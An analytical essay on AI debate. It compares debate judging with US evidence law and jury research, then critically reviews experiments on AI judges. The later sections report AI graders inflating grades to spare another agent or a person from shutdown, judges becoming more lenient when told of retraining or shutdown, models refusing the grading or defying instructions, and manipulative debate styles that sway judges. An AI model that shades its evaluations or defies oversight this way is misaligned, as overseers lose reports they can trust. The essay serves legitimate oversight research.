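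Another difficulty is that the stakes might properly change the degree of belief itself. If so, a judge who reports a probability would still have to hear about them. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) considers this view and the alternative, that stakes change only how much evidence an outright belief requires, and favours the alternative for beliefs held by AI systems. On that view, reporting a probability keeps the stakes out, apart from smaller judgements like those about the slides.

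In the debate about the compound, the judge would then report that it is 80% likely to be safe, and Bob's argument about children's food would not change that number. Regulators could apply one pair of losses to food crops and another to cotton. Douglas opposes taking such decisions away from scientists, partly because they may be the only people who know what could go wrong. That worry applies less to the judge of an AI debate, who usually knows less than the debaters and no more than the developers. If the developers want the debaters' views on the losses, they can hold a separate debate about them.

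### When the number is also the reward

Now suppose the developers use the judge's number as the reward, so that Alice gets 0.8 and Bob gets 0.2. Reporting the number then has consequences of its own. Bob no longer gains by arguing that a mistake would be harmful, but he can still argue that a lower number would be good for the world.

This should work less well when the answer is obvious. In the 2 + 2 debate, a judge who has to report the probability that the answer is 4 can't reward Bob's plan without stating something they know is false. Many people who would bend a voting rule for a good cause would hesitate to do that.

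When the answer is uncertain, the appeal may work better on a reported probability than on an ordinary verdict. It changes a verdict only if it moves the judge past the threshold, but any shift in a reported probability changes the debaters' rewards. If concern for children moves the judge from 0.80 to 0.75, Bob's reward rises by a quarter, from 0.20 to 0.25. It would be hard for anyone, perhaps even the judge, to tell that 0.75 wasn't the judge's honest estimate. Asking for a probability therefore deals with legitimate arguments about the consequences of error, but debaters still have an incentive to make illegitimate ones as long as their rewards depend on that probability.

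### Three hard cases

Consequences are a proper reason for a ruling when the question is itself moral. If the question is "Should farmers be allowed to spray this pesticide near schools?", values are part of the subject. A debater can properly argue that a ban would protect children and that their health matters more than the harvest, but not that a verdict for the ban would train better systems. One way to tell the two arguments apart is to imagine that nobody will ever read the verdict or use it for training. Only the argument about children would still hold.

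Appeals to the judge's own values are harder to classify. "You have always put children's safety first" is evidence if the question is what the judge would prefer, as it was with the vacation, but it shows only what the judge already thinks if the question is what is right.

Many questions that look factual are also partly moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "thick" terms, such as "dangerous", that both describe and evaluate. "Safe" is another, since it means roughly that the risk is low enough to accept. Debaters who disagree about whether one illness in a million is acceptable are therefore still debating safety. Developers could instead ask how many people in a million would fall ill, which has a factual answer, but that answer wouldn't settle whether the number is too high.

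**The question rests on a false assumption.** Suppose someone asks "What dose of the compound kills locusts?" and no dose does. The best response is to say so, and a judge asked to choose between two doses needs the option of choosing neither. This response addresses the question because the fact that no dose works changes the correct answer. "Drought is a bigger threat than locusts" may be true and more important, but it ignores the question because it doesn't affect which dose kills them.

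Now suppose that two grams does kill locusts but also poisons the wells. Two grams is still the correct answer to which dose kills locusts, though the warning about the wells is useful. If the question is which dose farmers should use, the answer may be "none". Developers who want to hear about the wells should therefore ask what farmers should do, and accept that the judge will have to weigh values to answer.

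**The true answer is dangerous.** Suppose the question is how to turn a compound into a nerve agent. Alice gives a method that works. Bob deliberately gives one that doesn't, and tells the judge that rewarding Alice would help people make weapons. That is a serious reason not to reward Alice's answer, even though Bob's is wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that hardly anyone objects when values influence which questions scientists investigate or how people use the results. The dispute is about the stages in between, when scientists gather evidence and accept theories. Douglas adds that societies put other values ahead of the search for truth, for example by limiting experiments on people and by cancelling an expensive particle accelerator. These are decisions about whether to do the research, and the equivalent here is deciding not to hold the debate.

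Sometimes the danger becomes clear only after the debate has started. A vote for Bob would then teach debaters that a wrong answer can win if it comes with a warning. A vote for Alice would make the system more likely to give out dangerous methods, even if the developers kept the transcript secret. It seems better to cancel the debate and reward neither side.

But cancelling helps whoever is losing. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a cancelled debate 0, a debater with a 10% chance of winning can expect 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 from continuing, and would do better to persuade the judge that the subject is too dangerous to discuss, almost whatever the subject is. Someone other than the judge should therefore decide whether to cancel, preferably before either debater knows who is losing.

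## How do courts keep advocates to the facts, and does it work?

Trial courts already have someone other than the fact-finder who can stop an argument. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, suggested in *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* that designers of AI debates should learn from evidence law, which governs what the two sides in a trial may present. Trials have skilled advocates, the stakes can be high, and lawyers have long experience of what goes wrong when a fallible person decides which side is right.

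O'Keefe suggested that debate designers could use the rules of evidence to see which kinds of argument have caused trouble and watch for them. Designers could also adopt some of the rules, either by training debaters not to make certain arguments or by having a mediator remove them before the judge reads the debate. One respondent called this "eminently sensible" but pointed out that evidence law is specialised for arguments about guilt and innocence, and may not carry over to other questions.

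In an American jury trial, the judge decides questions of law, and the jury decides questions of fact, such as whether the defendant fired the shot. The judge in an AI debate therefore has the jury's role, and most AI debates have no equivalent of the courtroom judge.

### Relevant evidence that jurors don't hear

Under Rule 401 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less probable. This standard is easy to meet, but a pure appeal to the verdict's consequences doesn't meet it. For example, Bob's plan for preventing human extinction doesn't make any answer to 2 + 2 more probable.

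Rule 403 lets the courtroom judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. The UNC School of Government's *703.2 Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time* explains that evidence is unfairly prejudicial when it is likely to make jurors decide for a bad reason, such as anger, fear or pity.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied both rules in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997). In 1993, police arrested Johnny Lynn Old Chief after a fight in which somebody fired a gun. Prosecutors charged him with assault and with breaking a law that bars most people with felony convictions from having guns. For the gun charge, they had to prove that he had such a conviction, and Old Chief offered to admit it. He didn't want jurors who were deciding whether he had committed an assault to learn that his earlier crime was also an assault,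 which had seriously injured someone. The prosecutor refused the offer, the trial judge let the jurors see the record, and they convicted him on every charge.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision five to four. The majority agreed that the name of the earlier crime was relevant, since it helped show that the conviction was of a kind the law covered. But it could also lead jurors to reason badly. They might conclude that a man who had committed one assault had probably committed another, or that a bad person deserved punishment whether or not he was guilty of the crime charged. They might also feel, as a legal handbook the Court cited warns, that wrongly convicting someone with a criminal record isn't so serious.

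Inferring one assault from another is reasoning about the facts, and courts exclude it because they think jurors give it too much weight. Punishing someone for being bad is a decision based on the juror's values. The idea that wrongly convicting a bad person matters less is harder to classify, because how much harm a mistake would do can be a proper reason for requiring more or less proof. A juror who cares less about wrongly convicting Old Chief will accept weaker evidence against him. But criminal courts have already set one standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, and they don't want jurors to lower it for defendants they think less of.

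The Court also told trial judges to compare a piece of evidence with its available substitutes. Old Chief's admission proved everything the record did without the risk of unfair prejudice, so the record added almost nothing. The Court reasoned that if judges looked at each item alone, a lawyer could always offer the most inflammatory version of the evidence and risk only having to fall back on a milder one.

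The majority didn't want to remove all moral force from trials, though. A defendant usually can't make prosecutors accept a bare admission in place of their evidence, because jurors may find it hard to send someone to prison based on an abstract statement. Prosecutors may tell a story that convinces jurors that a guilty verdict would be "morally reasonable". So American courts allow appeals to jurors' values as long as they come with evidence of what the defendant did. This compromise seems workable, but it gives a skilled lawyer plenty of opportunity to stir jurors' emotions, since the testimony that proves a shooting can also horrify them.

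### What lawyers may not ask for

Other rules limit what lawyers can say in their closing arguments. In most American courts, a lawyer can't ask jurors to put themselves in an injured person's place, for example by asking how much money they would want for losing a leg. Lawyers call this a golden rule argument, and courts object to it because it asks jurors to decide as if they were one of the parties. Some courts allow it when the dispute is over whether someone acted reasonably, because imagining yourself in that person's position may help answer that question.

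A prosecutor also can't ask jurors to "send a message" to other criminals. In *United States v. Monaghan* (1984), the federal appeals court in Washington explained that prosecutors mustn't urge a conviction to protect community values or deter future crime, because the jury might then convict for reasons unrelated to guilt. This is the closest that courtroom rules come to Collman's problem, because "Convict him, and others will think twice" is an argument from the training signal, except that it's about influencing would-be criminals instead of AI debaters.

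Lawyers in civil cases can often ask the jury to send a message when it is deciding on punitive damages, which exist to punish and deter. The argument is relevant there because the jury has to decide how much deterrence is needed.

These rules are hard to enforce because jurors have already heard an improper remark by the time anyone objects. The judge can tell them to disregard it or, if the damage is serious, start again with a new jury. The opposing lawyer may prefer to say nothing, because objecting draws attention to the remark. Appeals courts often let a conviction stand despite an improper argument if they think the jury would have convicted anyway. A lawyer with a strong case therefore risks little by breaking the rules, though one with a weak case may have more to gain.

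### Keeping the sentence from the jury

In most American criminal trials, the jury decides on guilt and the judge chooses the sentence. *Shannon v. United States* (1994) concerned whether jurors should be told what happens to a defendant they find not guilty by reason of insanity. A police officer in Tupelo, Mississippi, had stopped Terry Shannon, who said he didn't want to live any more, walked across the street and shot himself in the chest. He survived, and prosecutors charged him with possessing the gun because he had a felony conviction.

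Shannon argued that he had been insane at the time. He wanted the judge to tell the jurors that a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity would lead to his involuntary commitment. Otherwise, he argued, they might convict him because they thought the verdict would set him free. The judge refused and told the jurors to apply the law "regardless of the consequence", and they found him guilty.

The Supreme Court upheld Shannon's conviction, despite his good argument that jurors who aren't told the consequences of a verdict may imagine worse ones. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that the jury finds facts and the judge passes sentence, so information about the sentence is irrelevant to the jury's job and likely to distract from it. He also doubted that the truth would have reassured jurors. The law guaranteed only a hearing within 40 days, after which the court might release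 Shannon, and a juror who learned this might be even keener to convict. Finally, he thought the same argument would justify telling jurors about parole and minimum sentences, which would leave little of the rule against telling them about consequences.

Thomas allowed for some exceptions. If a prosecutor or witness says in front of the jury that the defendant would "go free", the judge may have to correct them. State courts don't have to follow *Shannon*, and they are divided on whether to tell jurors what happens after an insanity verdict. Piel's *In the Aftermath of State v. Becker* reviews the arguments and favours telling them.

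Federal courts still apply the principle. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction *6.22 Jury Consideration of Punishment*, listed on the court's website as revised in March 2026, tells jurors not to consider punishment when deciding whether the government has proved its case. In 2025, however, the same court approved instructions informing jurors that cooperating witnesses had faced the death penalty. A witness in that position has a strong reason to say what prosecutors want to hear, so jurors could use the penalty to assess whether the testimony was true without considering whether anybody ought to be executed.

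### The acquittal nobody can overturn

Jurors can acquit someone they are sure broke the law because they think the law is unjust or the punishment too harsh, which is called jury nullification. Judges tell jurors to follow the law, but can't make them do it. Jurors deliberate in private and don't have to give reasons, and the US Constitution prevents prosecutors from appealing against an acquittal. The power works only in the defendant's favour, since a judge can throw out a conviction that the evidence doesn't support.

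The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged this in *Old Chief*. If a defendant's only conviction is an old one for a minor felony, jurors may think it foolish to convict an otherwise upstanding person for owning a gun. The Court said prosecutors would have to bear that risk and might consider it when deciding what to charge.

Some scholars think nullification is part of the juror's job. *Rule Departures and Making Law* describes a view that jurors may consider the consequences of following a rule, and depart from it when following it would defeat its purpose. Collman's judge treats the instructions for a debate the same way.

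Courts have argued about whether to tell jurors about nullification, their power to acquit a defendant even when the evidence proves guilt. In *United States v. Dougherty* (1972), antiwar protesters who had broken into the Washington offices of Dow Chemical, which made napalm, wanted the jury to be told of this power. The appeals court accepted that jurors have it and sometimes use it well. But the majority thought that jurors who felt strongly enough would use it without being told, and that telling them would make its use routine. Chief Judge David Bazelon objected in dissent that the court was hiding from jurors a power it admitted they had.

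Bazelon's point about candour is strong. If nobody tells jurors about their power to nullify, a defendant's chances may depend on whether someone on the jury happens to have heard of it. But jurors with bad values can use the power just as easily as those with good ones, and all-white juries in the American South used it to acquit white men who had murdered Black people.

An experiment published in 1985 by the psychologist Irwin Horowitz supports the majority's fear. Forty-five six-person mock juries each heard one of three cases, and some were told explicitly that they could set the law aside. Those juries spent less of their discussion on the evidence and more on the defendant's character and their own experiences. They were also less likely to convict in a mercy killing case, but more likely to convict a drunk driver who had killed someone.

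### What jurors do when the penalty changes

If jurors follow the instruction in *Shannon*, changing the penalty shouldn't change their verdicts. *On Informing Jurors of Potential Sanctions* (Teitcher, 2017) describes a 1978 test of this by the psychologist Norbert Kerr. He varied the charge (manslaughter, second-degree murder or first-degree murder) and made the penalty either mild (1 to 20 years in prison) or severe (25 years to life or death). Mock jurors convicted less often under the severe penalty when the charge was manslaughter or first-degree murder, but the difference was only marginally significant. For second-degree murder, they convicted slightly more often under the severe penalty.

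Most later experiments did not find the effect. *Severity of Penalty, Seriousness of the Charge, and Mock Jurors' Verdicts* (Freedman, Krismer and colleagues, 1994) reported no sign that a harsher penalty made mock jurors less likely to convict. The penalties ranged from a few years in prison to life, and the study had more than a thousand participants, according to Teitcher.

Teitcher then ran two experiments with a different design. Participants read about a man accused of stealing $5,200 from a company safe. In one version, a security guard also died, and the charge included manslaughter. Participants gave a verdict and estimated how likely it was that the man had committed the crime. Teitcher used these answers to estimate the likelihood of guilt at which a participant was as likely to convict as to acquit. If jurors demand more proof when more is at stake, this threshold should be higher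 in the manslaughter version.

In the first experiment, nobody told the 102 participants what the sentence would be, but on average they expected 7 years for theft and 16 for theft and manslaughter together. So withholding the sentence doesn't stop jurors from thinking about it. But the sentence they expected made little difference to their verdicts, since 51% convicted in the theft case and 45% in the manslaughter case, and their thresholds for convicting were also similar. In the second experiment, 297 people read the same cases, and the judge either named a range of sentences or didn't mention one.

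| Sentence the judge mentioned | Threshold, theft | Threshold, theft and manslaughter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 70% |
| 2 to 6 years | 76% | 77% |
| 7 to 20 years | 80% | 76% |

Teitcher concluded that the thresholds didn't differ, because their 95% confidence intervals all overlapped. But two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. In the theft case, the interval ran from 36% to 74% with no sentence and from 73% to 86% with the long sentence. The gap between the estimates is 21 points, with a standard error of about 9, which would normally count as significant. But it is the largest of fifteen possible comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows no clear effect, but it was too small to rule out a fairly large one.

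Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson (2018), in *A Re-examination of the Acquittal Biasing Effect of Offence Seriousness*, tested whether a more serious charge makes jurors less likely to convict, and looked for the effect at several stages of their reasoning. They gave 118 employees of a British company a description of the same violent incident, charged as either common assault or attempted murder. Both groups put the threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 82%. But on average, they put the probability that the defendant had committed the crime at 75% for assault and 65% for attempted murder. Guilty verdicts fell from 62% to 52%, which wasn't a statistically significant difference in a group this size.

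This might mean that the stakes distorted people's view of the facts without changing their standard of proof. That would be worrying, because the seriousness of a mistake should affect only the standard. But attempted murder is also harder to prove than common assault, since the attacker must have meant to kill, so even someone who read the evidence accurately should have given that charge a lower probability. Lundrigan and colleagues themselves note that Freedman's group, who found no effect, had used charges that all needed the same amount of evidence.

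Jurors can also be swayed the other way. Neuroscience News' *Severity of Crime Increases Jury's Belief in Guilt* reports a Duke University study in which mock jurors found the same evidence more convincing when the alleged crime was more serious. Horror at the crime and fear of a wrongful conviction may both influence jurors. If the two partly cancel out, an experiment can find no overall effect even though jurors are responding to the stakes.

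The strongest evidence comes from juries whose verdicts could lead to execution. In *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) studied trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, from 1772 to 1871, when England was abolishing the death penalty for one offence after another. They compared changes in conviction rates between offences that had lost the death penalty and those that hadn't, to separate the effect of abolition from general changes in how juries behaved. They also studied the American Revolution, which suddenly forced Britain to stop shipping convicts to its American colonies, so courts began to imprison them instead.

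The American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018) reports that abolishing the death penalty raised the chance of a conviction by 22 percentage points, and that the halt to transportation raised it by about 5. Both increases lasted. The estimate for transportation is less secure, because it only compares trials before and after the halt, and a war changes many other things. But the 22-point increase is very large, and it is hard to explain if the jurors were considering only the evidence.

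Some jurors may have wanted more proof before risking an innocent person's life, which is reasonable given how serious a mistake would be. Others may have been sure the defendant was a thief but thought nobody should hang for theft, which is nullification. The conviction rates don't show how many jurors had each reason.

Participants in an experiment know that nobody will be imprisoned or executed, so it isn't surprising that penalties affect them less. The difference also fits Collman's argument that people follow their instructions until enough is at stake. Lundrigan and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments that found an effect on verdicts all used homicide charges, where the penalty could be death or life in prison.

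Taking sentencing away from the jury may not help either. Kaplan and Krupa (1986) varied the penalty, the strength of the evidence and who controlled the punishment in an experiment with 215 people. The title of their paper, *Severe Penalties Under the Control of Others Can Reduce Guilt Verdicts*, states the main result. Under the division of labour in *Shannon*, someone else controls the penalty, so a juror who fears a harsh sentence can prevent it only by acquitting.

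### Trying to forget

Thomas relied in *Shannon* on what an earlier case had called "the almost invariable assumption of the law that jurors follow their instructions." Courts need this assumption because they couldn't hold a new trial every time a witness said something improper. But *Old Chief* contains a counterexample. The trial judge told the jurors to consider the earlier conviction only when deciding whether to believe Old Chief as a witness, and he hadn't testified. If they had obeyed, they would have had to acquit him on the gun charge, because they couldn't have used the conviction to find that he was a felon. They convicted him, presumably because they ignored the instruction or worked out what the judge should have said.

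In a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 studies with more than 8,000 participants, Nancy Steblay and colleagues found that inadmissible evidence still influenced mock jurors' verdicts after a judge told them to ignore it. Jurors followed this instruction better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible. That makes sense, because learning that a confession is unreliable gives jurors a reason to doubt it, while learning only that it breaks a rule does not. An appeal to the verdict's consequences is more like the confession that only breaks a rule, because the good it promises may be real, and a judge told to ignore it then has to disregard something they still believe.

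Rule 403 seems to have been written with the knowledge that instructions to juries can fail. Under its drafting notes in the US Code (2013), judges deciding whether to exclude evidence should consider how well an instruction to the jury would work. If it wouldn't work, they have more reason to exclude the evidence.

Professional judges can also be swayed by information they aren't allowed to use, despite knowing the rules and having years of practice. In 2005, Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave more than 250 judges hypothetical cases, some of which included such information. The judges had trouble ignoring what one side had demanded in settlement talks, a client's private conversation with a lawyer, and an alleged rape victim's sexual history, even when they had just ruled the information inadmissible themselves.

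The judges did ignore a confession that police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer. They also ignored what a search had found when deciding whether police had been justified in making it. So training may help judges with some familiar problems, but it doesn't give them a general ability to disregard information.

In 2015, the same three researchers published experiments with more than 1,800 judges on whether sympathy affects rulings. In one case, judges had to decide whether pasting a false visa into a genuine passport counted as forgery. Some read that the man had come to the United States to earn money for his sick daughter's treatment, others that a drug cartel had sent him to kill somebody. Neither story affects what forgery is, but judges were more likely to call it forgery when they read that the cartel had sent him. The question was unclear enough for them to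 choose the answer they preferred and still give a legal reason for it.

That result is probably the most relevant one for AI debate. No lawyer in these cases asked the judges to decide out of sympathy. The facts about the daughter were enough to sway them, so a ban on such appeals would have made no difference.

### A second official

One reader of O'Keefe's proposal asked why anyone should think the rules of evidence had evolved to help courts find the truth. The rules might have come to serve other purposes of the legal system, and the people who changed them might have been wrong about which evidence misleads jurors. O'Keefe replied that finding the truth is the rules' stated aim, and that most exclusions make sense as corrections for human error. The low bar for relevance also fits that aim. Courts narrowly interpret the exceptions, such as the privilege that protects what clients tell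 their lawyers. Other goals mostly affect other parts of the legal system, such as the high standard of proof, which makes it more likely that the guilty go free than that the innocent go to prison.

This answer explains the purpose of the rules well, but it doesn't show that they work. Courts seldom find out for certain whether a verdict was right, so they have had few chances to learn which rules improved accuracy. When the Supreme Court explained in 1948 why prosecutors can't use a defendant's bad character to prove guilt, it cited "practical experience". The experiments suggest that courts could judge fairly well from this experience what jurors find hard to ignore, but not whether telling them to ignore it would help.

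AI debate mostly lacks the courts' separation between ruling on evidence and deciding the case. Lawyers usually argue about whether evidence is admissible when the jury can't hear them. If the trial judge had accepted Old Chief's offer, the jurors would never have known what his earlier crime was, or that anyone had argued about it. In policy debate, the person who votes also hears the improper argument and the dispute over whether it is allowed. So does the judge in a single-judge AI debate, who is in much the same position as the judges who had to disregard a privileged conversation after ruling it inadmissible.

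A courtroom judge can also be wrong or biased, as the experiments on sympathy show. But a lawyer who wins over the judge in a jury trial gains only a favourable ruling on the evidence, and still has to convince the jury. The ruling is also on the record, so a higher court can correct it, as happened in *Old Chief*, while nobody can correct a juror's private reason for voting. A mediator of the kind O'Keefe suggested would similarly separate ruling on arguments from deciding the debate. If the debate is in writing, the mediator can also remove an improper argument before the judge reads it. This isn't possible with a lawyer's closing remark, which jurors hear as soon as the lawyer says it.

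## Are the judges of AI debates in fact moved by stakes, values and prior beliefs?

Removing improper arguments from a debate is worth the trouble only if those arguments sway judges. Recent experiments show that both human and AI judges respond to more than the evidence. The results are fairly clear that the way debaters argue and judges' prior beliefs affect judgments, but much less clear about whether stakes do.

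### Telling an AI judge what its verdict will cause

Gupta and colleagues found that AI judges mostly became more lenient after reading what their safety ratings would lead to. This is the closest test so far of whether appeals to a verdict's consequences sway AI judges.

The main claim rests on 72 comparisons, each measuring how much a judge's share of "unsafe" labels changed after the judge read about a consequence. The comparisons cover every combination of three judges, four kinds of response (good, subtly harmful, openly harmful, or a refusal), two collections of risky requests (HarmBench and WildGuard) and three consequences (retraining, shutdown or wide release). Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of the 72 changes were zero or negative, and calculate that this would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

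The full tables show 56, but ten of those are exactly zero, which leaves 46 changes towards leniency and 16 towards strictness. Six of the ten zeros come from refusals that one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had never labelled unsafe, so it couldn't have become more lenient on them.

| Judge | HarmBench (lenient / zero / stricter) | WildGuard (lenient / zero / stricter) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9 / 3 / 0 | 1 / 6 / 5 |
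| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 11 / 0 / 1 | 5 / 0 / 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 / 0 / 2 | 10 / 1 / 1 |

On HarmBench, the judges nearly always became more lenient. On WildGuard, only DeepSeek-V3 did so consistently, while the other two became stricter twelve times and more lenient six times.

The calculation also wrongly treats the 72 comparisons as independent. Each judge rated each set of responses once under neutral instructions, and that single result is the baseline for all three consequences. If the judge flagged a few too many responses by chance in the neutral run, it will look lenient in all three comparisons. For example, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 15 of the 150 good HarmBench responses under neutral instructions and 11 under each of the other versions. This counts as three lenient results, but four responses flagged by chance in the neutral run could explain all three.

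Averaging over the three consequences leaves 24 results, of which 17 shifted toward leniency, 5 shifted toward strictness and 2 did not shift. If both directions were equally likely, at least 17 of the 22 shifts would be toward leniency slightly less than 1% of the time. Even this overstates the evidence, because all three judges rated the same responses, so their results aren't independent. The shift toward leniency is probably real, at least on HarmBench, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published figure suggests.

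The effect was also small. Averaged over judges and types of response, the share of "unsafe" labels fell by 3.0 percentage points when judges were told that low scores meant retraining, 2.6 when told that low scores meant shutdown, and 3.0 when told that high scores meant release. A judge weighing the consequences should have shifted more for permanent shutdown than for retraining, as the researchers predicted, but all three messages had about the same effect.

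The paper's best-known result is that DeepSeek-R1 became 9.8 points more lenient as a judge of subtly harmful HarmBench responses. This happened when it read that high scores would lead to release, although the abstract connects the change to warnings about retraining and shutdown. The shutdown warning made the same judge only 2.3 points more lenient on the same responses. On subtly harmful responses from WildGuard, the message about release made it 2.4 points stricter.

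Some changes were larger than 9.8 points. The researchers also used a third collection, MT-Bench, which contains general questions, but left it out of the 72. On MT-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 became 12.5 points more lenient towards flawed answers when it read about release, and 11.3 points stricter towards refusals when it read about shutdown. The researchers individually tested five changes, which they described as the largest, and found all five significant. All five were towards leniency, so they didn't include the 11.3-point change towards strictness.

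### Stakes, or just extra text?

The neutral instructions described the judge only as a helpful assistant. The other versions added a note, marked as important, that explained the evaluation's purpose and then gave the consequence. In the shutdown version, for instance, the note described the evaluation as a critical safety audit. No version had a similar note without a consequence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of reading that the evaluation was important.

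AI judges' verdicts also vary when the same comparison is repeated. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two systems' answers to 500 prompts, then ran the comparison again with nothing changed. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, the score fell by about four points, although the new instructions didn't mention stakes. Mentioning stakes had a smaller average effect in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, who don't report repeating any comparison unchanged.

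A rough calculation shows how much the results might change if the same judgements were repeated. Suppose that repeating a judgement flips 15% of the labels rather than 21%, because labelling one response is easier than choosing between two similar answers. In a set of 150 responses, about 22 labels would flip. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the total would typically change by about √22, or nearly 5 responses (3 percentage points). Most of the 72 changes are no bigger than that. A drop of 9.8 points would be unusual in a single comparison, but it is the largest of the 72, and the largest of many noisy results is usually much bigger than a typical one.

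The claim that DeepSeek-R1 never mentioned the consequences in its reasoning also needs some caution. The search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". A model explaining why instructions for making a dangerous chemical are harmful would surely use one of these now and then, so a count of zero suggests that the search may not have worked as intended. The tables also cover only 3,460 of the 4,560 judgements, mainly because nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's MT-Bench results are missing.

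Even if the effect is real, it might not carry over to a debate. The judge read about the consequences in its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and it has good reason to believe those. In a debate, the same claim would come from someone who wants to win, and the opponent could answer it. But a debater could also argue the point at length and choose the consequences that this judge cares about most.

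### When a low grade means a shutdown

Better evidence that AI judges respond to consequences comes from research outside debate. In Potter and colleagues' *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), AI models graded another AI agent's work, knowing that the agent would be shut down if its grade was low. In one task, the grader summarised a year of financial data and gave a grade from A to C. The data showed steady losses, so the company's guidelines required a C. In another, the grader scored twenty answers against a benchmark, and the researchers had made sure that the answers deserved to fail.

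The graders often raised the score. They had a record of how well they had worked with the other agent, and they protected cooperative partners more than uncooperative ones. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five models, found the same pattern, but with 50 runs per condition it could confirm the direction of the effect but not its size.

The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee whom the company would fire after a low grade. Graders were about as protective of the person as of the AI, so loyalty to other AI systems alone is unlikely to explain their behavior. They seem to have treated harm to whoever was being graded as a reason for a higher grade, much as some Old Bailey jurors may have been more lenient when a conviction could mean hanging.

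Because the shutdown threat was the same for good and bad partners, the extra text about stakes can't explain why good partners got more protection. The graders were given more than the threat, though. A judge who has never worked with either debater would have less reason to protect one.

Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes openly refused the task on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical. In a different task, which involved copying files, models from the Kimi family usually acknowledged in their reasoning that they were going against their instructions, and explained why. So reading a judge's reasoning can sometimes reveal that the judge is ruling on consequences, even though it didn't in the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

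### How debaters argue

Experiments with real debates have mostly studied style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* used four short detective stories, with one AI debater accusing the real culprit and another accusing an innocent suspect. Researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in a manipulative style and left the other side's alone. The four styles relied on first impressions, length, faulty logic and technical-sounding language. Sometimes the culprit's accuser used the style and sometimes the innocent suspect's accuser did, so the researchers could tell whether it helped regardless of who was right.

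Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, and earned a 50-cent bonus if they were right. On average, a manipulative style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for length. None of these was statistically significant on its own, because only a fraction of the participants saw each style.

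The researchers also screened each manipulated debate on six AI judges. They kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new one. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to arguments already known to sway some AI judge, and typical arguments in these styles would probably have a smaller effect. But training would also favour arguments that had worked on the judge, so the screening is partly realistic.

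These judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which averages to little better than guessing. The researchers treat the gap as an effect of speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and the first pair may have been easier.

About 30% of the participants correctly identified the side that had used a manipulative style. They had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have protected them, but they were asked about it after giving their verdict, so people who already disbelieved a side may have been quicker to call it manipulative. Most people didn't notice the style, and an instruction to ignore persuasive language, like the one Kenton and colleagues gave their AI judge, can only help judges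 who recognise such language.

These styles are ordinary rhetorical tricks, so the effect of an appeal to the verdict's consequences could be larger or smaller than 8.6 points.

### What the judge already believes

A judge may also start with an opinion about the answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Participants answered, took part in a debate or a consultancy where they could question the AI systems, and then answered again.

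| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% correct | 63.4% → 55.9% correct |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% correct | 59.3% → 64.3% correct |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The paper's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are debate's lead over consultancy, and the lead for sceptics isn't statistically significant. The lead was larger for mainstream judges mostly because consultancy, which uses a single adviser, lowered their accuracy so much. Mainstream judges who began with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Far fewer of them gave up a correct answer when the adviser had an opponent.

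This is good news for debate, but it may not be a hard test of prior beliefs. The two groups started with almost the same accuracy, so many of the claims probably didn't involve the beliefs they disagreed about. For example, someone who distrusts vaccines can still be right about cloth masks.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tied the claims more closely to the beliefs. It used ten technologies that most people know little about, with a true and a false general view of each. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a working supersonic aircraft is more likely to believe that the United States funded research into supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s than that it banned them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the specific statements. The study collected 507 judgements from people across five conditions and more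 than 75,000 from AI models. Roughly equal numbers of the people held the true and the false general view.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People's improvement after a debate is statistically significant, but the low starting point makes it look bigger. People guessing between two statements should be right half the time, so a group that guessed unluckily at first, learned nothing and guessed again would be expected to rise from 41% to 50%. The final figure of 57.6% is modest for a method meant to supervise very capable systems. Judges who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate did better, with 74% of them right.

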